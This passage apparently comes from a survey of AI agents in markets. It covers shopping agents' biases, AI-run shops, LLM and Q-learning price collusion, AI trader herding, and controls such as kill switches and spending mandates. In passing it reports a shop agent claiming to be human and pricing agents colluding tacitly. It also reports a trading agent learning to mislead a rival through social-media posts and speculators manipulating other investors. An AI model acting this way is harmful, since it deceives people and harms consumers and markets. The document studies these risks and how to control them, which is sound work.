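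One test measured patience by having models choose, on a user's behalf, between $100 now and a larger sum later. A model with an implied interest rate of 5 per cent, for example, would take the $100 unless waiting a year brought at least about $105. The rates ranged from 3.8 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For waits of one month, Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate was 24.8 per cent. In one run it chose the $100 over $105 a month later, partly on the grounds that an extra $5 didn't justify the bother of waiting.

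In another test, the model spent 30 rounds assigning four workers to tasks of different sizes. Larger tasks paid more, and the firm earned most when its most productive workers did them. The model was instructed to maximise revenue and minimise differences in pay, although equal pay would cost the firm about 30 per cent of its revenue. On a scale from 0 (favouring equality) to 1 (favouring revenue), Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.69 and every other model scored 0.33 or less. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.19, but each of its runs scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8, so a firm could not have predicted which goal the model would favour.

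Within a single test, most of the recent models came fairly close to having the consistent preferences that economists assume a decision-maker has. But those preferences came from the model, not its principal. A firm that switched from GPT-4.1, which scored 0.00 on the pay test, to Gemini 3 Pro Preview would have adopted a very different pay policy even with the same instructions.

Principals can avoid this by saying what they want. When Fish and colleagues specified an interest rate, the models they tested made the matching choice at least 94 per cent of the time. But principals have to foresee which preferences will matter.

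### What AI shoppers choose

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, studied shopping agents whose users had expressed no preferences. They built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. The agent received a picture of the page and an instruction to choose something that would suit a typical person. For each of eight kinds of product, such as staplers and toothpaste, they created 500 versions of the page, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges. Because the changes were random, the researchers could measure how these features affected the agents' choices. In the October 2025 version of the paper, the main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

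They fitted a standard economic model of choice to the results. Each product $j$ has an estimated attractiveness $U_j$, to which its price, rating, position and badges all contribute, and the agent picks it with probability

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{U_k}}$$

A feature that adds $\beta$ to a product's attractiveness multiplies its odds of being selected by $e^{\beta}$. For Claude Sonnet 4, the shop's "Overall Pick" badge added 1.06, which multiplies the odds by 2.9. The badge would raise a 10 per cent chance of selection to 24 per cent. A "Sponsored" label would reduce the same 10 per cent chance to 8.9 per cent.

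All three models favoured cheaper products with higher ratings and more reviews, as a sensible shopper would, but they also favoured products in the top row. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product up a row offset roughly a doubling of its price. If a page showed eight identical products, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5 per cent of the time, and one in the middle of the top row about five times as often. GPT-4.1 favoured the leftmost column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash those on the right.

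Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Position still affected their choices when they received a plain text list instead of a picture, so the effect didn't come from how they read images. People favour the top of a page too, and Allouah and colleagues didn't test human shoppers, so their results don't show that people would choose better.

The agents also missed products that were obviously better. When one product was slightly cheaper than seven otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9 per cent of the time. When one was instead rated 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 missed it in 29 per cent of trials and GPT-4o in 72 per cent. Larger differences led to fewer mistakes. The newest models made almost no mistakes when the instruction named a budget, a brand or a colour.

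This study tests autonomy, because the agent chooses without asking anyone, and a little pro-activeness, because it has to decide what a typical person would want. It doesn't test reactivity or social ability, because the page doesn't change and the agent has nobody to talk to. Castelfranchi's idea of autonomy from stimuli is most useful for explaining the position effect. If moving a product up a row changes what the agent buys, its behaviour depends too much on its latest input and too little on its goal. The missed bargains are failures of rationality, which isn't one of Wooldridge and Jennings's four properties.

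Sellers can exploit these tendencies. Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite one product's description to make the shopping agent more likely to choose it, without inventing any features. This raised the product's market share by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the shopping model. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but one raised the share of a phone cover by 23.6 points. Developers can also shift demand unintentionally. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top.

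### A market with agents on both sides

In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), the sellers were agents too. The simulated markets had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent could search, send messages and pay, and a business's agent could answer messages and propose orders. The businesses' agents couldn't look for customers, so only the customers' agents had much scope for initiative.

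Each customer wanted certain items and one or two other features, such as outdoor seating. The customer's utility from a purchase was

$$U = V \times F - P$$

where $P$ is the price paid, $F$ is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and $V$ is twice the average price of the items. Suppose a meal costs $12 on average, so that $V$ is $24. A suitable restaurant that charges $10 yields $14, but one without the outdoor seating yields a loss of $10. Menus and descriptions didn't settle everything, so an agent had to ask questions.

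When the customers' agents started from the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total utility. The leading companies' models did worse when they had to search for themselves. They still beat a shopper who knew every price but not which businesses offered the other features, so asking questions evidently helped.

Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. When the list grew from three businesses to a hundred, customers' total utility fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result probably understates what it could do. Yang and Zhai's inequality implies that an ideal agent never loses from having more options. Most of these agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business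 it found, but its customers didn't benefit.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that contacting unsuitable businesses fills the model's context with irrelevant detail and makes a poor offer more likely to arrive first. Every model strongly tended to accept the first proposal it received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer.

Agents in the marketplace need social ability as well as autonomy and pro-activeness. They communicated well enough to find out what they needed, but they negotiated poorly by taking the first offer. Taking it was also a failure of pro-activeness, because an agent whose goal is the lowest suitable price should keep looking. This is an example of Wooldridge's problem of balancing goals against events, since the agent responds to a message at the expense of its goal. If real shopping agents behaved this way, restaurants would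 have more reason to invest in faster replies than in better food.

### Shops run by a model

In the first phase of Anthropic's Project Vend, in 2025, an AI agent called Claudius ran an office shop using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Unlike simulations, the project involved suppliers who didn't deliver and customers who enjoyed causing trouble. At one point Claudius claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. It was good at finding suppliers, for example when someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, but it passed up many lucrative opportunities, and Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius".

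Anthropic described a second phase of Project Vend in December 2025. The shopkeeper ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, had software for tracking customers, and operated two machines in San Francisco as well as machines in New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks in which it lost money became rare. According to *Project Vend's Phase Two Is What Happens When You Let an AI*, a post on the technology blog CalcSnippets, discounts fell by roughly 80 per cent after Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive.

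If that figure is right, the shop did better when its agent had less freedom, contrary to the simple view of autonomy as a constraint. But Anthropic kept changing the models, tools and organisation throughout, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* adds that the shopkeeper still made legal errors and that people could still manipulate it. *Wall Street Journal* reporters talked another vending agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

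In 2026, Andon Labs gave agents whole premises to manage. Luna, the agent that runs its San Francisco shop, had $100,000 to spend. The September podcast episode *World's first AI store manager* describes Luna signing a lease, haggling with suppliers and hiring staff. In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written a policy on lateness, forgotten it, and acted only after a reminder.

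The shop opened in April, and by September it had hardly any customers and was losing money quickly, according to Slashdot's summary of a visit. A café in Stockholm run by Mona, another of the company's agents, apparently started better, because PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described business as booming after two weeks.

Of all these trials, only the shops and the café exercise the four properties together, and several of their failures match a weakness in one of them:

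- Selling at a loss to persistent customers is a weakness in both social ability and autonomy.
- Passing up lucrative opportunities is a weakness in pro-activeness.
- Luna's response to the lateness came far too late, which is a weakness in reactivity. The cause was a lost memory, so it also reflects poor control over internal state.

The legal errors don't fit this scheme, because an agent can act alone, respond promptly, take the initiative and negotiate well while being wrong about the law.

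These trials are weak evidence about the profitability of AI shopkeepers, because they had no similar human-managed shop for comparison and new shops often lose money. Publicity may also matter more than sales. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the San Francisco shop beyond marketing the company behind it.

### Whether economic theory describes these agents

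Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, give two reasons to expect AI agents to behave like the decision-makers in economic models, which would be convenient for economists. Developers build AI systems by optimisation, and in several experiments language models chose as if they maximised expected utility. Agents that behaved this way would be close to Parkes and Wellman's *machina economicus*.

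Hadfield and Koh nevertheless do not accept this conclusion, because they think there is too little evidence about whether the models have stable preferences, or about how they form and revise beliefs. They also compare training a model to writing an employment contract. Developers can't completely specify what they want a model to do, just as no contract can cover every circumstance, so with AI models "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". In one experiment they cite, a model that researchers had trained to write insecure code also suggested that someone having trouble with a spouse hire an assassin.

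Part of their case is now dated. They cite tests in which GPT-4 Turbo, the best model of 2024, did only 33 per cent better than guessing on strategic economic problems, and in which most models barely beat guessing on profit maximisation. But in Fish and colleagues' simplest pricing task, Gemini 3 Pro Preview earned 97 per cent of the possible profit. Although the tests differ, this result makes it hard to argue that language models in general can't maximise profit. The doubt about what a model is optimising is much less dated, since a more capable model can pursue the wrong aim more effectively.

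Small departures from what people want may matter more in a whole market than in a single purchase. Suppose agents buy drinks for 1,000 households, half of which prefer cola and half lemonade. If each agent independently picks the wrong drink one time in ten, about 50 lemonade drinkers get cola and about 50 cola drinkers get lemonade. Total demand is still about 500 of each, so prices still reflect what people like. Now suppose all the agents use a model that favours the first item on the list, which is cola, and one in ten lemonade drinkers gets cola as a result. Demand becomes 550 to 450, and the price of cola may rise although nobody's taste has changed.

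Hadfield and Koh conclude that prices remain informative if each consumer is small relative to the market and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Allouah and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that the mistakes would average out, because all users of the same model inherit its preference for certain positions. However, Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Dai and Koh in which agents' mistakes change demand in a way that lowers prices, and consumers can gain more from the lower prices than they lose from the mistakes.

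Searching more widely is also less valuable if an agent only roughly understands the person it represents. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang in which AI "clones" search an unlimited number of other clones to find partners for their owners. When enough traits matter, even small errors in the clones make this worse than meeting two people in person. Such errors should matter much less for a purchase that depends on price and one or two features than for the choice of a business partner.

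Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, is more optimistic. In remarks that Cowen (2026) quotes in *The economics of agents*, Collison expects personal agents to reward better products, because they will research purchases that people now make in a hurry. Firms would earn less from forgotten subscriptions and overpriced insurance offered at the end of a booking. Collison acknowledges that this assumes the agents will act in the consumer's interest, and leaves open whether they will all choose the same product or cater better to individual tastes.

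Allouah and colleagues found some evidence of concentration. Their agents never chose certain brands of stapler, and Claude Sonnet 4 picked one fitness watch 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for the other two models. But those agents were choosing for a typical person. An agent told that its owner has small wrists and swims every day might well choose a different watch.

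## Prices and stability when many agents trade, 2020 to 2026

If shopping agents find the best offers, sellers should have to compete harder. But sellers use software too, and two pricing programs may settle on high prices that no person chose. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing or communicating.

### Why a price cut may not pay

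Suppose two shops sell slightly different lemonades, and each bottle costs its shop $1. Every day 100 customers come by, and each buys one bottle from either shop or nothing. If the shops charge $p_1$ and $p_2$ dollars, the number of bottles the first shop sells is

$$q_1 = 100 \times \frac{e^{4(2-p_1)}}{e^{4(2-p_1)} + e^{4(2-p_2)} + 1}$$

Its sales fall as its own price rises and grow as the other shop's price rises. These are the profits at three pairs of prices:

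| First shop's price | Second shop's price | First shop's daily profit | Second shop's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | $22 | $22 |
| $1.92 | $1.92 | $34 | $34 |
| $1.66 | $1.92 | $41 | $20 |

When both shops charge $1.47, neither can earn more by changing only its own price, so this is the competitive price. A single owner of both shops would charge $1.92, which gives the highest joint profit. Customers would then buy 73 bottles a day instead of 94.

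If the second shop charges $1.92, the first does best by cutting its price to $1.66, which earns it $7 more that day. But if the second shop responds by charging $1.47 the next day, the first can earn at most $22, $12 less than before the cut. A shop that expects this response has good reason to stay at $1.92, even if the owners have never spoken.

High prices alone don't prove that sellers are colluding. The sellers may not know that cutting prices would raise their profits, in which case a better-informed rival could undercut them.

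### Algorithms that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether software would learn to retaliate by itself. Their simulated market had the same costs and pattern of demand as the lemonade example. Each seller used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each action in each situation. Here the action was choosing one of 15 prices and the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so the table had 3,375 cells (15 × 15 × 15).

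After setting price $a$ in situation $s$ and earning a profit of $\pi$, the algorithm updates one cell:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the new situation, $\alpha$ is the weight on new experience, and $\delta = 0.95$ is the value of a dollar of profit in the next period relative to a dollar now. The algorithm usually sets the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one, which it does less often over time. The algorithms exchanged no messages, started with no information about the market and had no instruction to collude.

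Calvano and colleagues measured the extra profit as a share of what perfect collusion would add:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{average profit} - \text{competitive profit}}{\text{joint-maximum profit} - \text{competitive profit}}$$

Across 10,000 combinations of settings for learning and experimentation, $\Delta$ ranged from 70 to 90 per cent. In the lemonade example, each shop would make a profit of about $32 a day if $\Delta$ were 85 per cent.

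To find out why prices stayed high, they forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging $1.78, the other typically responded by cutting its own price by 13 per cent. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut that earned the highest immediate profit lowered the cutter's long-run profit more than 95 per cent of the time. Algorithms that couldn't remember past prices, and so couldn't retaliate, earned only modest extra profits. $\Delta$ fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four.

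After learning, each algorithm only looks up the last pair of prices and sets its next price, so it is close to Wooldridge's purely reactive agent. It can retaliate because its input includes the previous prices.

The main objection is that learning takes too long. With mid-range settings, the algorithms needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is more than 2,000 years for a shop that changes its prices once a day. Calvano and colleagues accept that the time scale is an open issue, but note that prices begin to rise much earlier.

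A second objection is that the high prices come from poor learning. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Abada and Lambin suggesting that the algorithms explore too little, and that forcing them to explore more pushes prices towards the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues checked whether each algorithm could have done better against its rival's final strategy, and found that the loss was usually below 0.5 per cent. A smarter rival could therefore have gained little once learning had ended, but the pair might still have reached different prices if both had explored more.

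### Language models as price setters

A ready-made language model needs no training period in the market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 in the same two-seller market for 300 periods at a time. In each period the model received its cost, an upper limit for sensible prices, up to 100 periods of results, and its own earlier notes. It did not receive the demand formula or any indication that its competitor was also a program.

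Fish and colleagues instructed both sellers to maximise long-run profit, using one of two versions of the instructions. In the first, they repeated this aim and added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the second, they encouraged aggressive experiments and mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran each version 21 times.

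Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions. On the scale of the lemonade example, the second version led to an average price of $1.69. The first led to clearly higher prices, sometimes even above $1.92, and to profits close to the joint maximum. When asked, agents with the first version also answered that a lower price would sell more, so missing information doesn't explain the difference.

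An owner can't easily predict the effect of such wording. In another test, Fish and colleagues told the agents to prefer early profits to later ones. In theory this should make retaliation less of a deterrent, but the average price stayed at $1.69, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often.

When one seller had the first version of the instructions and the other had the second, the seller with the second version charged less and earned more. A firm that tests its instructions would therefore have a reason to drop the first version, which led to the highest prices. But if both firms switched to the second, their prices would still be above the competitive level.

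Of the 239 sentences in the agents' notes that mentioned a price war, 221 were about avoiding one, which suggests a motive for their pricing. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early periods of each run, erased the agent's notes, and inserted a sentence about the danger of a price war. Prices rose by about 4 cents. Inserting a sentence about undercutting the competitor instead lowered them by about the same amount. This experiment is much better evidence than the notes alone, because a model's stated reasons may have little to do with what it does.

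The evidence for punishment is weaker than in the Q-learning experiments. With the first version of the instructions, a 10-cent price cut by one seller was associated with a cut of only about 1 cent by the other in the next period. With the second version, the other seller's cut was about a fifth of a cent. Responses this small would hardly deter a seller who understood them. The agents may keep their prices high because they expect retaliation that mostly doesn't happen.

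The August 2026 version of the paper adds a test of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, using the first version of the instructions. The model's average price was $1.79 and its average profit was $27, compared with profits of $22 under competition and $34 at the joint maximum. Better models have therefore not removed the problem, though GPT-5.2's profits were further from full collusion than GPT-4's.

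Fish and colleagues found that prices stay high with random changes in demand, products of unequal quality and sellers with different instructions. This partly answers a further objection, that their market is unrealistically simple. They found a similar effect in auctions, where the auctioneer received much less than the item's full value when the two bidders' instructions pointed out that low bids make wins more profitable. But all these tests had only two competitors and no new firms entering to undercut them, and Fish and colleagues acknowledge that real markets are more complex in many ways.

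### Coordination without messages

These pricing agents influenced one another only through prices, so they don't meet the 1995 definition of social ability, which requires agents to interact through a communication language. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises similar experiments in which firms run by language models chose quantities. The firms had memories and divided several product markets among themselves without exchanging messages.

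Wooldridge's broader 1999 wording fits all these cases better. A language-model seller that plans to avoid a price war arguably also passes Huhns and Singh's test, because it expects its rival to respond. A Q-learning seller does not, because its table records the rival's last price like any other fact about its environment. Yet Q-learning sellers retaliated much more strongly than language-model sellers. Programs can therefore coordinate without exchanging messages or representing one another as agents.

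A market supervisor therefore can't treat an empty message log as evidence of competition. Prices might still be higher where agents can communicate, since Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by Andon Labs in which language models used messages to collude.

### AI speculators

Traders in a financial market can also make more money if they all trade less. Suppose a share costs $100, two speculators know that it is worth $110, and every thousand shares they buy raises the price by $1. If they compete, each buys about 3,330 shares, the price rises to about $106.70, and each makes about $11,100. If each buys only 2,500, the price rises only to $105 and each makes $12,500. Other investors then see a price further from the share's true value.

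Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found in 2024 that reinforcement-learning speculators can learn to hold back in this way, even though each can only infer the other's trades from price movements. Hadfield and Koh explain this as a learning trap. A speculator that trades aggressively may lose money through bad luck, and its algorithm then lowers its estimate of how profitable aggressive trading is. Since the algorithm rarely tries aggressive trading again, the estimate stays too low. Bad luck with cautious trading has a less lasting effect, because the algorithm keeps trading cautiously and corrects its estimate. The speculators share this bias against aggressive trading, so they end up acting like a cartel.

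In 2026 Dou and Goldstein studied AI that plans ahead. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate "positive-feedback investors", who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. For example, speculators might buy a share to start a rise, wait for these investors to follow, and sell to them at the higher price. This is more worrying than holding back, which only slows the price's move toward the share's value, because it pushes the price away from that value.

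*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of language-model trading agents, describes a reinforcement-learning trader that controlled a language model's posts on a simulated social network. The trader learned to use the posts to mislead another trader that based its trades on the network's sentiment, and raised its own profit by about 50 per cent.

AI traders could also make prices harder to interpret, even if they don't coordinate. Brunnermeier (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to understand or predict the agents. If investors can't tell why an agent is buying, they learn less from the price.

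Similar behaviour among agents can also help a market. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a simulated market for one asset, with language-model traders, a market maker and traders that bought and sold at random. As language models replaced the random traders, the price moved closer to the asset's fair value, because the models detected the gap and traded to close it. Random traders are an easy standard to beat, but the result shows that agreement between agents isn't dangerous in itself, at least when their information is accurate.

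### When similar agents sell together

Agents can cause trouble if they all sell for a reason unrelated to the shares' value. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated a market in which AI agents manage the savings of many clients. Each agent forms a view of 20 large American companies, chooses a portfolio, runs an automatic risk check and trades. Price movements combine 33 years of real returns with the effect of the agents' trades.

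The agents rely on a few language models, which tend to agree. If $H$ is the sum of the squared market shares of the models' providers, $\rho$ is the part of a model's view that all models share, and $h$ is the part that depends on the individual client, then a very large number of agents hold views as varied as those of

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{(1-h)\left[\rho + (1-\rho)H\right]}$$

independent investors. One provider had about 80 per cent of chatbot use in September 2026, which makes $H$ 0.66. With $\rho$ at 0.48 and $h$ at 0.4, millions of clients have views as varied as those of two people. Even perfect diversity among providers would raise this only to 3.5.

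Kohli found that these similar views did not cause market-wide selling. An agent that likes one company usually sells shares in another to pay for it, so shared views lead to crowding in particular shares. The market-wide selling came from the risk checks. Half the agents cut their holdings when measured volatility rises, and 30 per cent halve them when a client has lost more than 15 per cent. Their sales push prices down, and this can trigger more sales. If each 1 per cent fall leads to sales that cause a further fall of $\kappa$ per cent, the total fall is

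$$\frac{\text{initial fall}}{1-\kappa}$$

With $\kappa$ at 0.5, a 2 per cent fall becomes 4 per cent. In Kohli's full model the cascades die out sooner, because each additional sale moves prices less.

Kohli measures danger by how far the agents push prices down over five days, using the fall that is exceeded only 1 per cent of the time. This fall was 1.4 per cent when agents managed 5 per cent of the market and 2.2 per cent when they managed 15 per cent. It was roughly one and a half to two times as large as the fall with a traditional automated adviser that used the same views but reviewed each client only once a month.

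Kohli tried several remedies with agents managing 5 per cent of the market:

| Remedy | Change in the danger measure |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular model providers | no clear change |
| Strong random variation in each agent's views | +12% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| Limiting the agents' trading when they trade heavily together | −35% |
| Varying the risk rules between clients | −52% |
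| The last three remedies together | −63% |

The combination had no measurable cost to clients. Having more providers did limit the damage from a different danger, a false or hostile signal from a single model. When such a signal affected a provider with 80 per cent of the agents, prices fell by about 1 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent when it affected one of ten equal providers.

Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10 per cent of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points. In the 2008 replay they made the low slightly less severe, because they had sold early and begun to buy back before the market reached it.

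Each of these agents is reactive in the 1995 sense. The danger arises because so many of them respond to the same change at once, and two of the remedies slow the agents down. Reactivity can therefore serve one client well but harm the market, and a definition of a single agent can't capture that effect.

The exact figures depend on strong assumptions. Kohli's agents follow fixed rules and aren't language models, and the share of the market they manage is hypothetical. The model also leaves out investors who watch for forced selling, who could soften a fall by buying or deepen it by selling first.

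### Three kinds of trader

Agents with different goals may cause different kinds of problems. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained three types of reinforcement-learning trader, differing only in their rewards, on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. An "arbitrageur" was rewarded for profit and penalised for risk and frequent trading, a "manipulator" earned a bonus for trading a lot, and a "herd-follower" earned one for following recent price trends.

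The herd-followers had the most frequent spells of heavy losses, but these were short, while the manipulators had the fewest and longest. The arbitrageurs' returns varied most from hour to hour, but their performance relative to risk was the steadiest. Aldridge and colleagues suggest that regulators should target particular kinds of behaviour instead of limiting all volatility.

The experiment gives little support for that advice. Each trader learned separately from recorded prices, which its trades could not change, so its losses don't show how it would affect a market. For the same reason, the "manipulator" could not manipulate prices and was just a frequent trader. Aldridge and colleagues say their findings rest on one training run per set-up and on visual inspection of charts. On two of the three currencies, one version of the arbitrageur learned to hold nothing.

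### From simulations to real markets

Simulations are good at showing that something can happen and at finding its cause. Fish and colleagues could rerun a period with one note replaced, and Kohli could rerun a crash with the same clients and different risk rules. Nobody can rerun a real market. But a simulation can't show how often an effect occurs in real markets, or whether customers, regulators and new competitors would remove it.

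Simulated traders may not behave as their designers intend. *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (2026) reports a test of two language-model market simulators in which only the description of the investor's attitude to risk changed. More cautious descriptions did not consistently lead to smaller orders. A researcher who creates "cautious" investors this way may therefore not be studying cautious behavior.

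Hadfield and Koh cite a study of German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017, as real-world evidence of collusion. Fish and colleagues cite one study that found algorithmic pricing makes tacit collusion easier in online retail, and another that found firms adopting AI pricing increased their markups faster than others. The last result is harder to interpret, because firms that gain market power for other reasons may also be more likely to buy such software. More recently, Fish and colleagues report, Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI for pricing, but adoption alone doesn't show whether prices are too high.

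The best real-world evidence of simultaneous selling predates language models. Kohli recalls that in October 1987 investors had $60–90 billion in shares under "portfolio insurance", which used formulas to sell automatically as prices fell. In August 2007 investment funds with similar computer-driven strategies also sold at the same time. These cases show that shared rules can lead investors to sell together, but they involved far fewer funds and institutions than a popular AI adviser has clients.

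It is unclear whether today's language-model traders would behave the same way. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites simulated markets where similar prompts led to similar trades, but also Federal Reserve experiments in which language models followed the crowd less than people did. None of the studies in the survey applied economists' standard measures of herding to AI agents trading in live markets, and none recorded coordination there between agents of different firms.

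## Controlling and understanding AI agents in markets

Exchanges, regulators and payment companies already restrict what AI agents may do in markets, and they can do so without first settling whether language-model traders collude or panic together. Each of the four properties in the 1995 definition raises a different question of control. Autonomy raises the question of who can stop the agent, reactivity whether people can keep up with it, pro-activeness what its goal allows it to do, and social ability whom it may deal with.

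### Autonomy and the power to stop an agent

The European Union's rules on algorithmic trading, which have applied since January 2018, use an idea close to the 1995 notion of autonomy. They cover trading in which a computer algorithm sets some detail of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human intervention. The algorithm needn't be intelligent, so a version of the ten-line cola script that bought thirty shares whenever the price dropped below ten euros would be covered.

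A firm that trades this way must set limits in advance on the price, value and number of its orders. It must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once in an emergency. It must also count how often a strategy has run, and after a set number of executions the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The firm therefore keeps control without approving individual trades. In the United States, a 2010 rule gives control of such limits to the broker that connects a customer to the exchange, so the customer can't loosen them when trading goes badly.

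Owners of shop agents mostly have to work out for themselves how to oversee them. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, notes that AutoGPT required user approval for certain actions, and that its developers meant to relax this requirement gradually. Approval offers little protection if the owner sees only the facts the agent selects.

A spending limit can also miss long-term commitments. Suppose an owner lets a shop agent spend up to $5,000 at a time without asking. The agent could sign a three-year lease at $4,000 a month, committing the owner to $144,000, because each payment is within the limit. An owner whose agent can sign contracts, as Luna did in San Francisco, needs a limit on obligations as well as payments.

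### Reactivity and the speed of supervision

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about machines that act so fast and irrevocably that people don't have the information to intervene in time. In the passage Kolt quotes, Wiener concluded that we "had better be quite sure" that the purpose we put into such a machine is the one we really want.

If a faulty agent places $r$ orders a second worth $v$ dollars each, and a person takes $h$ seconds to notice and stop it, the unwanted trades come to

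$$r \times v \times h$$

An agent that places twenty $500 orders a second places $10,000 of orders a second, so a person who takes a minute to react lets through $600,000. An automatic limit of $50,000 would stop the same agent after five seconds. European rules require a firm's monitoring system to raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, so the limit would take effect at about the time the person is first alerted.

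The American trading firm Knight Capital had no effective limit of this kind in August 2012. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of its eight servers, and an old function on that server began sending out unintended orders. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody treated them as alerts. Staff then removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made the problem worse. The firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Staff were able to intervene, but they didn't understand the system well enough to do so effectively.

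Exchanges can also halt trading for everyone at once. American share trading normally pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day, pauses again at 13 per cent, and closes for the day at 20 per cent. A halt gives people time to find out what has happened, cancel mistaken orders and look for buyers. Even a short halt can help. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, a Chicago exchange paused trading in contracts on the S&P 500 for five seconds. The contracts' price steadied and then began to recover, although many individual shares kept falling for several minutes.

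Halts can backfire, however. In January 2016 China began pausing share trading after a 5 per cent fall and closing the market after a 7 per cent fall. Traders apparently rushed to sell before the market closed. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and the authorities suspended the rule. Software could make such a rush worse by reacting faster than people.

Brunnermeier argues that circuit breakers and kill switches are "partly an illusion" when people can't understand the agents. A halt gives people time but doesn't explain the agents' behavior, and the same agents return with the same goals when trading resumes. Cancelling an agent's orders also leaves its owner with whatever the agent has already bought. But a hard limit on an agent's trades works even if nobody understands the agent, and it would have saved Knight Capital most of its money.

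### Pro-activeness and what a goal leaves out

An agent that takes the initiative has to decide whatever its goal leaves open. Kolt discusses a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platform the agent may use, what deals it may make, or how it may market its products. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that if an objective omits something people care about, an AI system will often push that thing to an extreme value.

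An omission of this kind contributed to the flash crash. According to the official investigation, a large trader used an automated program to sell about $4.1 billion of the contracts that the Chicago exchange later paused. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If volume rises from 10,000 to 50,000 contracts a minute, for example, the sales of such a program rise from 900 to 4,500. The program therefore sold faster as trading became more frantic, even though the price was falling. It followed its instructions exactly, but its user presumably cared about the price.

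Payment companies are trying to make instructions to shopping agents more explicit. In September 2025 Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, a set of technical rules built around "mandates", which are instructions the user signs digitally. A user who is present for the purchase signs a cart mandate for particular items at a particular price. If the agent will buy something later on its own, the user signs an intent mandate, which describes what to buy, sets conditions such as a maximum price, and expires at a stated time.

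Suppose an owner signs an intent mandate on Monday for 40 bottles of lemonade for a street fair, at no more than $1 each, by Friday. On Wednesday the organisers cancel the fair. The mandate is still valid on Thursday, so an agent that buys the lemonade then has stayed within it. A human agent's authority might already have ended because, as Kolt explains, it can lapse when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. Software can check an expiry date far more easily than it can apply this standard, but the expiry date doesn't prevent Thursday's purchase. To avoid it, the agent has to notice that the cancellation has removed the reason for its goal.

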